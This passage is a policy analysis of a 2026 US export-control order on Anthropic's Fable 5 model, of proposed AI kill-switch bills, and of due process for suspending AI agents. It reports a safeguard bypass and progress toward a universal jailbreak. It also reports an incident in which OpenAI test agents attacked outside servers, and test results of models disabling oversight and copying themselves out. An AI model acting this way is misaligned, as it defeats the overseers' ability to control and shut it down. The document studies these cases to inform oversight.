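Neither fits the order well. The regulation is about particular countries, but the order covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But they know of no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner, whatever the use.

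Commerce had never used the interim power before, according to an export control expert cited in a Reuters report (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The Act also sets out an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

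### Is using a model an export?

If an American engine maker shows controlled designs to a Canadian engineer in its Ohio office, US law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a "foreign person", a term that excludes US citizens and permanent residents. The order's validity depends largely on whether a foreign person who asks Fable 5 a question and reads the answer has received such a release.

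*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling. The model's weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them. Commerce might instead be controlling dangerous answers, since the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items. Instructions for building a cyberweapon could meet that definition. Most broadly, Commerce might be controlling any use of the model.

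Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the government's legal authority was plausible. The published text made the government's position look weaker. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers, and didn't name any controlled items that the models could help someone make.

The Harvard essay also argues that ordinary use isn't a release, because a customer receives an answer and never sees the weights, the design or the source code. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that potential access to technology isn't a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely was not an export, provided they received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still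 on Commerce's website in June 2026.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take this as a sign that Commerce lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt about existing law.

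Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If enough replies can reproduce much of what a model does, access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay counters by comparing models to ordinary software. Skilled engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is less convincing if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code, and Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek use distillation.

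### The Amazon report

Lutnick's letter cited the danger from foreign military intelligence but gave no supporting facts. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the reported reason was instead that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had reason to want Fable 5 to succeed.

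The reported reason doesn't match the remedy well. If the bypass was dangerous, American criminals could misuse it too, but the order left Americans free to use the model. The public was protected from American misuse only because Anthropic couldn't carry out the order as written.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a fuller version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. He also claimed that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official speaking to Fox Business blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

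Anthropic replied on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness. But every model Anthropic tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

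If that is right, the case for the order is much weaker, because attackers could have immediately gotten the same help from GPT-5.5. Switching off Fable 5 would then have prevented almost no harm, however likely they were to attack.

However, Anthropic's tests only repeated the tasks in Amazon's report, and the same technique might have unlocked something worse. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that officials believed the technique gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic denies this and says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be powerful evidence, since the Commerce Department issued the order, but it is Anthropic's account of what CAISI's researchers think.

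A few days before the order, the head of red-teaming at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spoke of "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, according to The Stack. A universal jailbreak would bypass the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had found one. That may well have been true, but progress towards one is a better reason for caution than the narrow finding Anthropic described. Neither Sacks nor Anthropic cited AISI's work as a reason for the order.

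More than 80 security executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and asking for the restrictions to end. The letter shows that many people in the field found the order excessive, but the signers may not all have seen Amazon's evidence. Most of what the public knows about that evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that the order restricted.

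Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, by the company's own measurements. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The filter was a much narrower remedy than switching off the model, but it wasn't ready on 12 June, so officials who thought the danger was urgent would have needed another way to limit it for about two weeks.

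### Those who lost access

If the furniture maker's purchasing agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped getting answers that Friday evening. Anthropic's other models still worked, so the firm could have moved the agent to Claude Opus 4.8, perhaps in minutes. Switching would have been harder for a large company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for every tool and autonomous agent that might call either model, including software that automatically adopts the newest one. Companies also had to check that using a replacement wouldn't break their promises to customers.

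The law firm warned that indirect use might need a licence too. For example, if Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for Americans, the furniture maker might have broken export law by letting a Canadian bookkeeper read reports that the agent wrote with it.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, but Commerce lifted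 the controls a week later, so an injunction would have had little left to stop.

Legion's claim about the scale of its loss is hard to believe. Fable 5 had been available for three days, and the models that Legion must have used until then still worked. Most other customers were in the same position, so a similar order could probably do more damage than this one did. If Commerce had switched off a model that businesses had relied on for a year, far more of their agents would have failed. Legion's complaint that the order cut it off without warning is much stronger and doesn't depend on how much it lost.

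Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick's second letter restored their access to Mythos 5 after two weeks.

Users in allied countries lost access without warning, according to a University of Surrey press release on how mid-sized countries should respond. Reports conflict over whether Britain asked for an exemption. Stan (2026) wrote in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Keir Starmer's government had lobbied for one and Washington had answered "zero chance". Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), vc.ru's Russian summary of the coverage.

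British banks lost less than the row suggested, because they had no access to Mythos even before the order. iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reports that they wanted it to check their own systems, and that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, thought the delay had something to do with the US administration. For most people in Britain, the order meant losing Fable 5.

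### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they can test the models and their safeguards before release. It will promptly tell them about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research and help develop a voluntary, industry-wide security standard.

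Anthropic presents these undertakings as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already mentioned, without elaborating, a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It isn't clear whether Commerce demanded any of the undertakings as a condition of lifting the controls, since Anthropic had good reason to offer more than the law required while its best products were switched off.

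Lutnick said on 30 June that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up only voluntary cooperation on new models, and no statute required Anthropic to get approval before a release. The export letter had in effect imposed that requirement on Anthropic alone for eighteen days.

### Anthropic's own standard

Anthropic couldn't easily object to a shutdown power in principle, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power two days before the letter arrived. In an essay of 10 June, he proposed requiring qualified third parties to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According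 to The Decoder, Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

In its statement on the order, Anthropic said that such a power should be exercised through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic isn't neutral, having just lost its best products, but Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process, and the four members of Congress asked Lutnick for much of the information that Anthropic lacked.

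The order was not transparent, because the public had to learn its legal grounds from a leaked letter. Commerce had a good reason to keep the details of the bypass secret, since publishing them could have helped attackers, but that doesn't explain why it didn't publish the legal grounds.

The evidence on whether the government acted fairly is mixed. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem before the letter arrived. It also met frequently with officials afterwards, but its customers had neither opportunity. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release only days before the letter. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but didn't order the company to do so. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over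 military uses of Claude, so some observers suspected that officials had singled it out.

The letter was clear about what Anthropic had to do, but not about what would end the restriction. Italy's data protection authority had handled ChatGPT better in 2023, when it listed OpenAI's conditions for return within two weeks of its order. Anthropic accepts that part of the difficulty is that nobody has agreed on how to measure the seriousness of a bypass, which leaves governments with no standard for when to act. It has proposed scoring each one on four things:

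- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first of these. Anthropic wrote the scale after its own models were restricted, so the scale shouldn't settle this case, but officials could use something like it to define a trigger in advance.

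The order's technical basis is the hardest part to judge. Commerce may have had good evidence that it couldn't publish, and the new filter shows that there was at least something to fix. Anthropic has published more evidence than the government has, and if its comparison with other models is accurate, the order was a mistake. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. One of the four, Ted Lieu, helped introduce the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

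## What emergency powers have lawmakers proposed since?

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would give the federal government the power to order them to do so. Most other American proposals would create only the requirement, or neither. The difference is large for the furniture maker, because under the requirement alone nobody in government could force a shutdown against its wishes.

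The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) followed the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, but the text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers. This may be why the bill is so poorly suited to dealing with that attack.

### Which companies the Act covers

The Act applies to a company that meets three tests. The company must operate a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The definition includes software that uses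 AI to operate autonomously, and therefore includes agents.

The furniture maker uses an agent but doesn't sell one, so the Act would never apply to it directly. An order would go to its model provider instead. A big software company that builds an agent on a rented model and sells that agent to thousands of customers could itself be covered.

The revenue test could exempt new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so if the test applies to each model separately, Anthropic would have been exempt for Fable 5 until 2027. If "such technology" means all of a company's AI systems, Anthropic would have been covered. The secretary of homeland security could settle this, because the bill requires the secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the risk from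 abilities such as hacking, and how developers release their models' weights. The release method matters because a company that only publishes weights for download may not be offering a service.

### What would trigger an order

The secretary, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

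- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

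Only the item about deaths and economic damage requires any harm. The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission, but the list is open-ended. Read literally, the definition would cover an AI purchasing agent that is told to save money and starts hoarding cheap glue. No reasonable official would shut down a model for that, but the bill relies on the official's judgment to prevent it because its wording does not.

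The trigger is narrow in that the incident must already have happened. A strong suspicion that one is coming isn't enough. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the words "credible risk" appear only in the part about what companies should be able to do, not in the part about what the secretary may order. This difference may matter less in practice, because concealment and loss of control count as incidents and could happen well before anyone got hurt.

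*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" both the Hugging Face attack and the hacking abilities of the two Claude models. The claim about Claude is doubtful. Officials worried in June that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and misuse it, but a model that obeys a criminal isn't obviously hiding anything or resisting shutdown. The evidence also came from Amazon's researchers, whose work was probably "structured testing", which the bill excludes. The bill would not stop Commerce from sending another export control letter.

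### From an order to a fine

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may require a company to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down.

Lieu's office describes a graduated response that runs from a slowdown to a full shutdown. The text is weaker than that. The secretary must only *consider* requiring companies to be able to take the milder steps:

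- slowing a model down, or limiting its users or computing power;
- disabling one of its abilities;
- moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The secretary could probably order a slowdown in any case, since the listed actions are only examples of what an order may include. But if the rules don't require companies to build the controls for a slowdown, the secretary might have to choose between suspending accounts and switching off the model.

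A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of what the system did), which keeps the measure reversible and saves evidence. The company must also tell affected users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review, which is useful because a company can in good faith report a revocation that never reached half of its gateways. The secretary must also send Congress a report on the incident. The bill doesn't set an expiration date for orders.

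The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill gives these rights to the company alone and doesn't mention its customers.

The Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions, in each case after a hearing. A company that just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its technology, so the larger maximum would be more than 14 times that amount. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the Act.

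One exception looks like a mistake. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The drafters presumably had late paperwork in mind, but the exception also applies to the emergency provisions. If a software bug made a company's switch fail during an attack, the company could argue that it had a month to fix the bug.

### Suspending an account

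The Act's account provisions come closest to overriding a single principal. Companies must be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that they or the secretary identify as posing a risk of a covered incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the terms of service. If the furniture maker's agent had been involved in a covered incident, the secretary could order the provider to suspend the firm's account. That would be far less disruptive than disabling the model for everyone. The bill doesn't define "use pattern", but blocking one might be narrower still, for instance if the provider refused only requests to scan suppliers' networks.

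But the U.S. House text creates no credential scheme for agents. It doesn't require agents to carry an identity, and it doesn't set up a register of them, so banks and merchants would have nothing new to check. Suspending the account would withdraw the model-access key but leave the payment token and the timber merchant's login working. The firm could then connect the agent to another provider's model. To stop it again, someone would have to notice that it was the same agent, and the secretary would have to issue another order.

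### Would it have applied to Hugging Face?

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill probably would not have covered the attack involving an OpenAI model, for two reasons given in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). First, a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside one of OpenAI's own tests. Second, the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and OpenAI hadn't released the model.

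The department's lawyers could answer both points. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that are running code on another company's servers have left that environment. OpenAI could reply that the attack still counted as "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The third-party requirement is in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing power. So OpenAI might qualify because of its public products, and the unreleased model because of what it cost to develop. The department's arguments are decent, but a drafter who wanted to include such an attack would have done so explicitly. Lieu's own press release refers to future incidents in which "a deployed AI model" goes rogue.

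Even on the reading that most favours the government, an order would have come after the attack was over. The duty to report wouldn't have helped much either, because it gives a company 15 days from when it becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so it could have waited until 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended.

The bill has good reason to exclude tests. Developers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown to learn how to prevent it, and they might do this less if they had to report every time a model resisted. The bill could keep that protection and still cover another incident like the one involving Hugging Face if the exclusion ended once a test affected somebody else's computers.

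### Other powers to order a halt

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have handled the testing problem better. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI *development* if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". A model still in the laboratory is clearly in development, and the secretary wouldn't have to wait for an incident. But officials would have had to show that a catastrophe was close, and an attack that ended with four stolen code repositories, though serious, is hard to call a catastrophe.

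Most of the FRONTIER Act concerns audits. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess developers' practices. The act's emergency provision is a power to suspend development, and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties against a company that disobeyed.

In Britain, one MP's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have let the government order the shutdown of an AI system or a data centre running one. According to Mondaq, ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the technology had been compromised and was likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. Unlike Lieu's bill, the amendment would have allowed an order before any harm occurred. The word "compromised" suits a system that hackers have taken over, but a court might not apply it to an agent that went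 wrong by itself. Shutting down a data centre would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the AI system.

All three powers depend on someone else to carry out the order. DW points out that Lieu's bill would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven private companies.

### Duties without a power

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The companies would decide when to use it, and the bill wouldn't let the government overrule a company that knowingly kept a harmful model running. Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a bill with the same name in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

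Of these bills, only the Stop Rogue AI Act is mainly about agents. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want NIST to write standards for finding agents on a network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and controlling them. The standards would cover how people grant and revoke an agent's access, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Those people are the organisation's own staff, so a hospital that found an unknown agent on its network would have a recommended way to cut it off, but no official could order it to do so.

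Gottheimer says his bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent", as quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. That overstates the bill's effect, because a state issues driving licences and can revoke them, whereas NIST writes standards, issues no licences and cannot enforce what it writes. The standards could still make a later revocation power workable, because an authority can't revoke the credentials of an agent that nobody can identify. They would also meet a need, since 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro.

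On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order telling state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory AI kill switch was feasible. It is often called a kill-switch order, but it doesn't impose one (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). Five days after signing, Newsom named the experts who would help (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The order revives parts of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

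According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the experts were to consider having an independent organisation continually verify that each switch works. Lieu's bill has no such provision. It requires the department to check after an emergency order, so a broken switch might not be discovered until an emergency. The experts were also to consider adding loss-of-control incidents, "such as the Hugging Face attack", to those that companies must report to the state. Requiring a switch would still need a change in state law.

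| Measure | What it would create | Who could order a halt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A power and a duty | Secretary of homeland security | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | A power, plus audits | Commerce secretary | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A duty | Nobody in government | Senate fast track blocked; House bill introduced |
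| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for organisations that use agents | Nobody in government | Introduced in the House in September |
| California executive order | Advice on a possible duty | Nobody | In force; advice was due on 16 November |
| UK amendment | A power | The government | Rejected by the government |

Bernie Sanders's Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would ban some systems outright and pause advanced development until a new regulator was operating, so it belongs to a different debate from the one about emergency powers.

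### Objections to the design

Adam Thierer expects companies to do only what the law requires. He told Reason that American drone makers fell behind China's because of years of approvals and paperwork, and he fears the same for AI. The drone comparison is weak because Lieu's bill doesn't require approval before a company releases a model. The objection that companies will do only the legal minimum is stronger, but it assumes that they already compete over how reliably they can shut their systems down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, replies that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut their systems down at all.

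Another supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who can stop their agents will win customers. If he's right, the market would produce much of the shutdown ability without a law, but it wouldn't give the government the power to use it. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, which likewise supports a duty to build the capability more than a government power to use it.

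Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that shutting down a model could disrupt workflows overnight at businesses that depend on it and cause economic harm if officials acted too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they tend to depend on the same few models and can't afford alternatives. A Mondaq article describes a hypothetical accountancy practice whose agent takes on new clients, runs the compliance checks and sends out the terms. The practice could manage without the agent for a few days, but perhaps not for months.

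The sponsors' best answer is that the bill requires proportionate orders, notice to users, and some consideration of backups and critical infrastructure. But the secretary has to consider critical infrastructure when writing the rules, not when issuing an order, and neither an accountancy practice nor a furniture maker is critical infrastructure. A stronger bill would require every order to explain why suspending particular accounts wasn't enough. Barlet thinks clear rules would make companies more willing to adopt AI, because uncertainty deters them more than regulation does.

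When Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI kill switch bill on 16 September, Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, wondered whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further. He called his bill imperfect but necessary, and complained that lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

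Lieu's financial thresholds address part of Paul's objection, since few makers of medical software earn $500 million from a model that cost $100 million in computing power. The thresholds don't clarify the phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer", and neither does proportionality, which limits what the secretary may order after an incident but doesn't define what counts as one. The objection to vagueness is stronger against Lieu's bill than against Kennedy's, because Lieu's would have an official interpret the unclear words, while Kennedy's would leave that to the company.

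Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would rather have mandatory monitoring than a shutdown switch. He told NBC that AI systems haven't reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and he thinks the debate shows how little some of the participants understand the technology. The Hugging Face attack supports his case for monitoring, since OpenAI stopped its agents once it knew about the attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points out that in controlled tests advanced models have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Those results are a reason to build and test the switch early, but they don't show that officials would use it better than the companies.

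### What Congress might pass

None of the American bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Kennedy had asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate but fails if a single senator objects. Paul objected, ending that attempt, and the Senate never voted on the bill's merits.

Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that his bill "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicted that the lame-duck session might produce limits on exports of AI chips. Members of both parties were trying to attach such limits to the annual defence bill, which has to compete for the same few weeks.

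Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. In January Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post, and Moran will help lead a new cross-party group on AI safety. President Donald Trump can still veto whatever they pass. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and in September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted. Giella thinks Trump may reconsider in this case, because AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties partly agree.

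*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't accepted her changes to the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, their bill would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, which would rule out much of what Newsom asked his experts to consider. Her new version would displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Lieu says he would reject any bill that prevents states from setting stricter rules than the federal government's.

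## What process is owed to the principal before or after a suspension?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security act first and hear objections afterwards. Normally, officials must tell people what they plan to do and why, and listen to the reply, before acting. A summary suspension, which takes effect before the affected party has had a hearing, is an exception for cases where waiting would be too dangerous.

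### When the hearing can wait

The leading American case is about disability benefits. A man named Eldridge had received them since 1968. In 1972 officials told him that, on the medical evidence, he had recovered. They invited him to send more information and then stopped the payments. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, rejected that argument for the US Supreme Court. The state must hold some kind of hearing before it takes property for good, he wrote, but the procedure it must follow before a temporary loss depends on three factors:

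- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help;
- what the government is trying to achieve, and what the safeguard would cost it.

Eldridge lost partly because he would receive all the missed payments if he won later, and partly because written medical reports are usually reliable.

Suppose an official suspects that the furniture maker's purchasing agent is breaking into a supplier's computers. In one respect the firm has more to lose than Eldridge did, since nobody will compensate it for the orders it misses. The risk of a mistake depends on what the official needs to establish. Server logs can show that somebody used the agent's token, but not whether the supplier had agreed to a security test. The owner could explain that in one phone call, which would put almost no burden on the government. Under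 Powell's test, the official should therefore call the owner before suspending the agent's credentials, unless the harm would occur before the call could be made or the owner might use the warning to hide evidence.

Powell's factors matter only if the government is taking someone's "liberty" or "property". A model-access key may not count as the firm's property, because the provider's contract may let the provider cancel it. A statute could avoid the argument by expressly giving the principal a right to a hearing.

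Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them, to see their file, and to be given reasons for the decision. Article 41 binds the Commission when it restricts a model, and the EU's Court of Justice applies much the same principle to national authorities that enforce EU law.

Article 41 has no express exception for emergencies, but the court has allowed one for freezing the assets of suspected supporters of terrorism. In *Kadi* (2008), it accepted that a warning would let a suspect move the money. In a 2011 case about an Iranian opposition group, it held that this reason justifies only the first freeze without warning. Before renewing a freeze, the authorities must give their reasons and hear the reply. The same rule would suit AI agents, because an owner can copy an agent as easily as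 a suspect can move money. An authority could suspend an agent without warning when necessary, but it couldn't extend the suspension without hearing the owner.

### How long can it wait?

In December 1986, a grand jury in Iowa indicted a bank president named Mallen for making false statements to the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. Six weeks later, the FDIC suspended him without first holding a hearing. By law, it had to hold one within 30 days of his request and decide within another 60. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) that the suspension could come before the hearing and that even a 90-day wait for a decision would often be acceptable.

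How long the government may delay depends on how badly the delay hurts the person, why the government needs it, and how likely the suspension is to be a mistake. The court thought a mistake unlikely in Mallen's case because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause that he had committed a felony.

An official who suspends an AI agent will rarely have anything as reliable as an indictment, so *Mallen* is poor support for keeping an agent suspended for 90 days. One substitute for an indictment would be an on-call judge who reviewed the official's evidence within a few hours, as judges do for search warrants.

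*Barry v. Barchi* (1979), an older case about a horse trainer, is closer to the furniture maker's position. Officials suspended the trainer's licence for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. He would probably have served the whole suspension before getting a hearing, so the court required one "without appreciable delay". If the purchasing agent is suspended during the four days in which a university takes bids for its library furniture, a hearing on the fifth day would do little to help the furniture maker.

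### Grounding a pilot

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues certificates to pilots, mechanics and airlines, can withdraw them, and has long experience of suspending them before an appeal is decided. Under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), it must normally tell a pilot the charges and listen to the answer. If the pilot appeals to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, the appeal pauses the order and the pilot can keep flying. But if the FAA declares that safety requires immediate action, the order takes effect at once.

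Pilots must hand over their certificates after an FAA emergency order, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. They have two days to ask the NTSB to decide whether there is really an emergency, and it has five days to answer. They also have ten days to appeal against the order itself. An appeal leads to a hearing with witnesses within 30 days and a final decision within 60. The NTSB can reject the FAA's version of the facts.

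The five-day review protects pilots much less than it seems to. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the judge holds no hearing, must assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true, and issues a ruling the pilot can't appeal. Congress created this review in 2000, after the FAA had grounded Bob Hoover, a famous airshow pilot whom several doctors had found fit to fly. According to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, a critical account from that year, none of the first 24 petitions succeeded. One was from an airline dispatcher who had answered the FAA's questions about her training in March and heard nothing until it suspended her in August. The judge called the FAA's silence "quite dismaying" but ruled against her. He told the article's author that it would be hard to think of any circumstances that could justify pausing an order.

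A 2012 rule change let judges consider the pilot's evidence but kept the assumption that the allegations are true, according to *Final rule hones NTSB role in enforcement appeals* by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. AOPA had complained that the FAA won 95% of these challenges.

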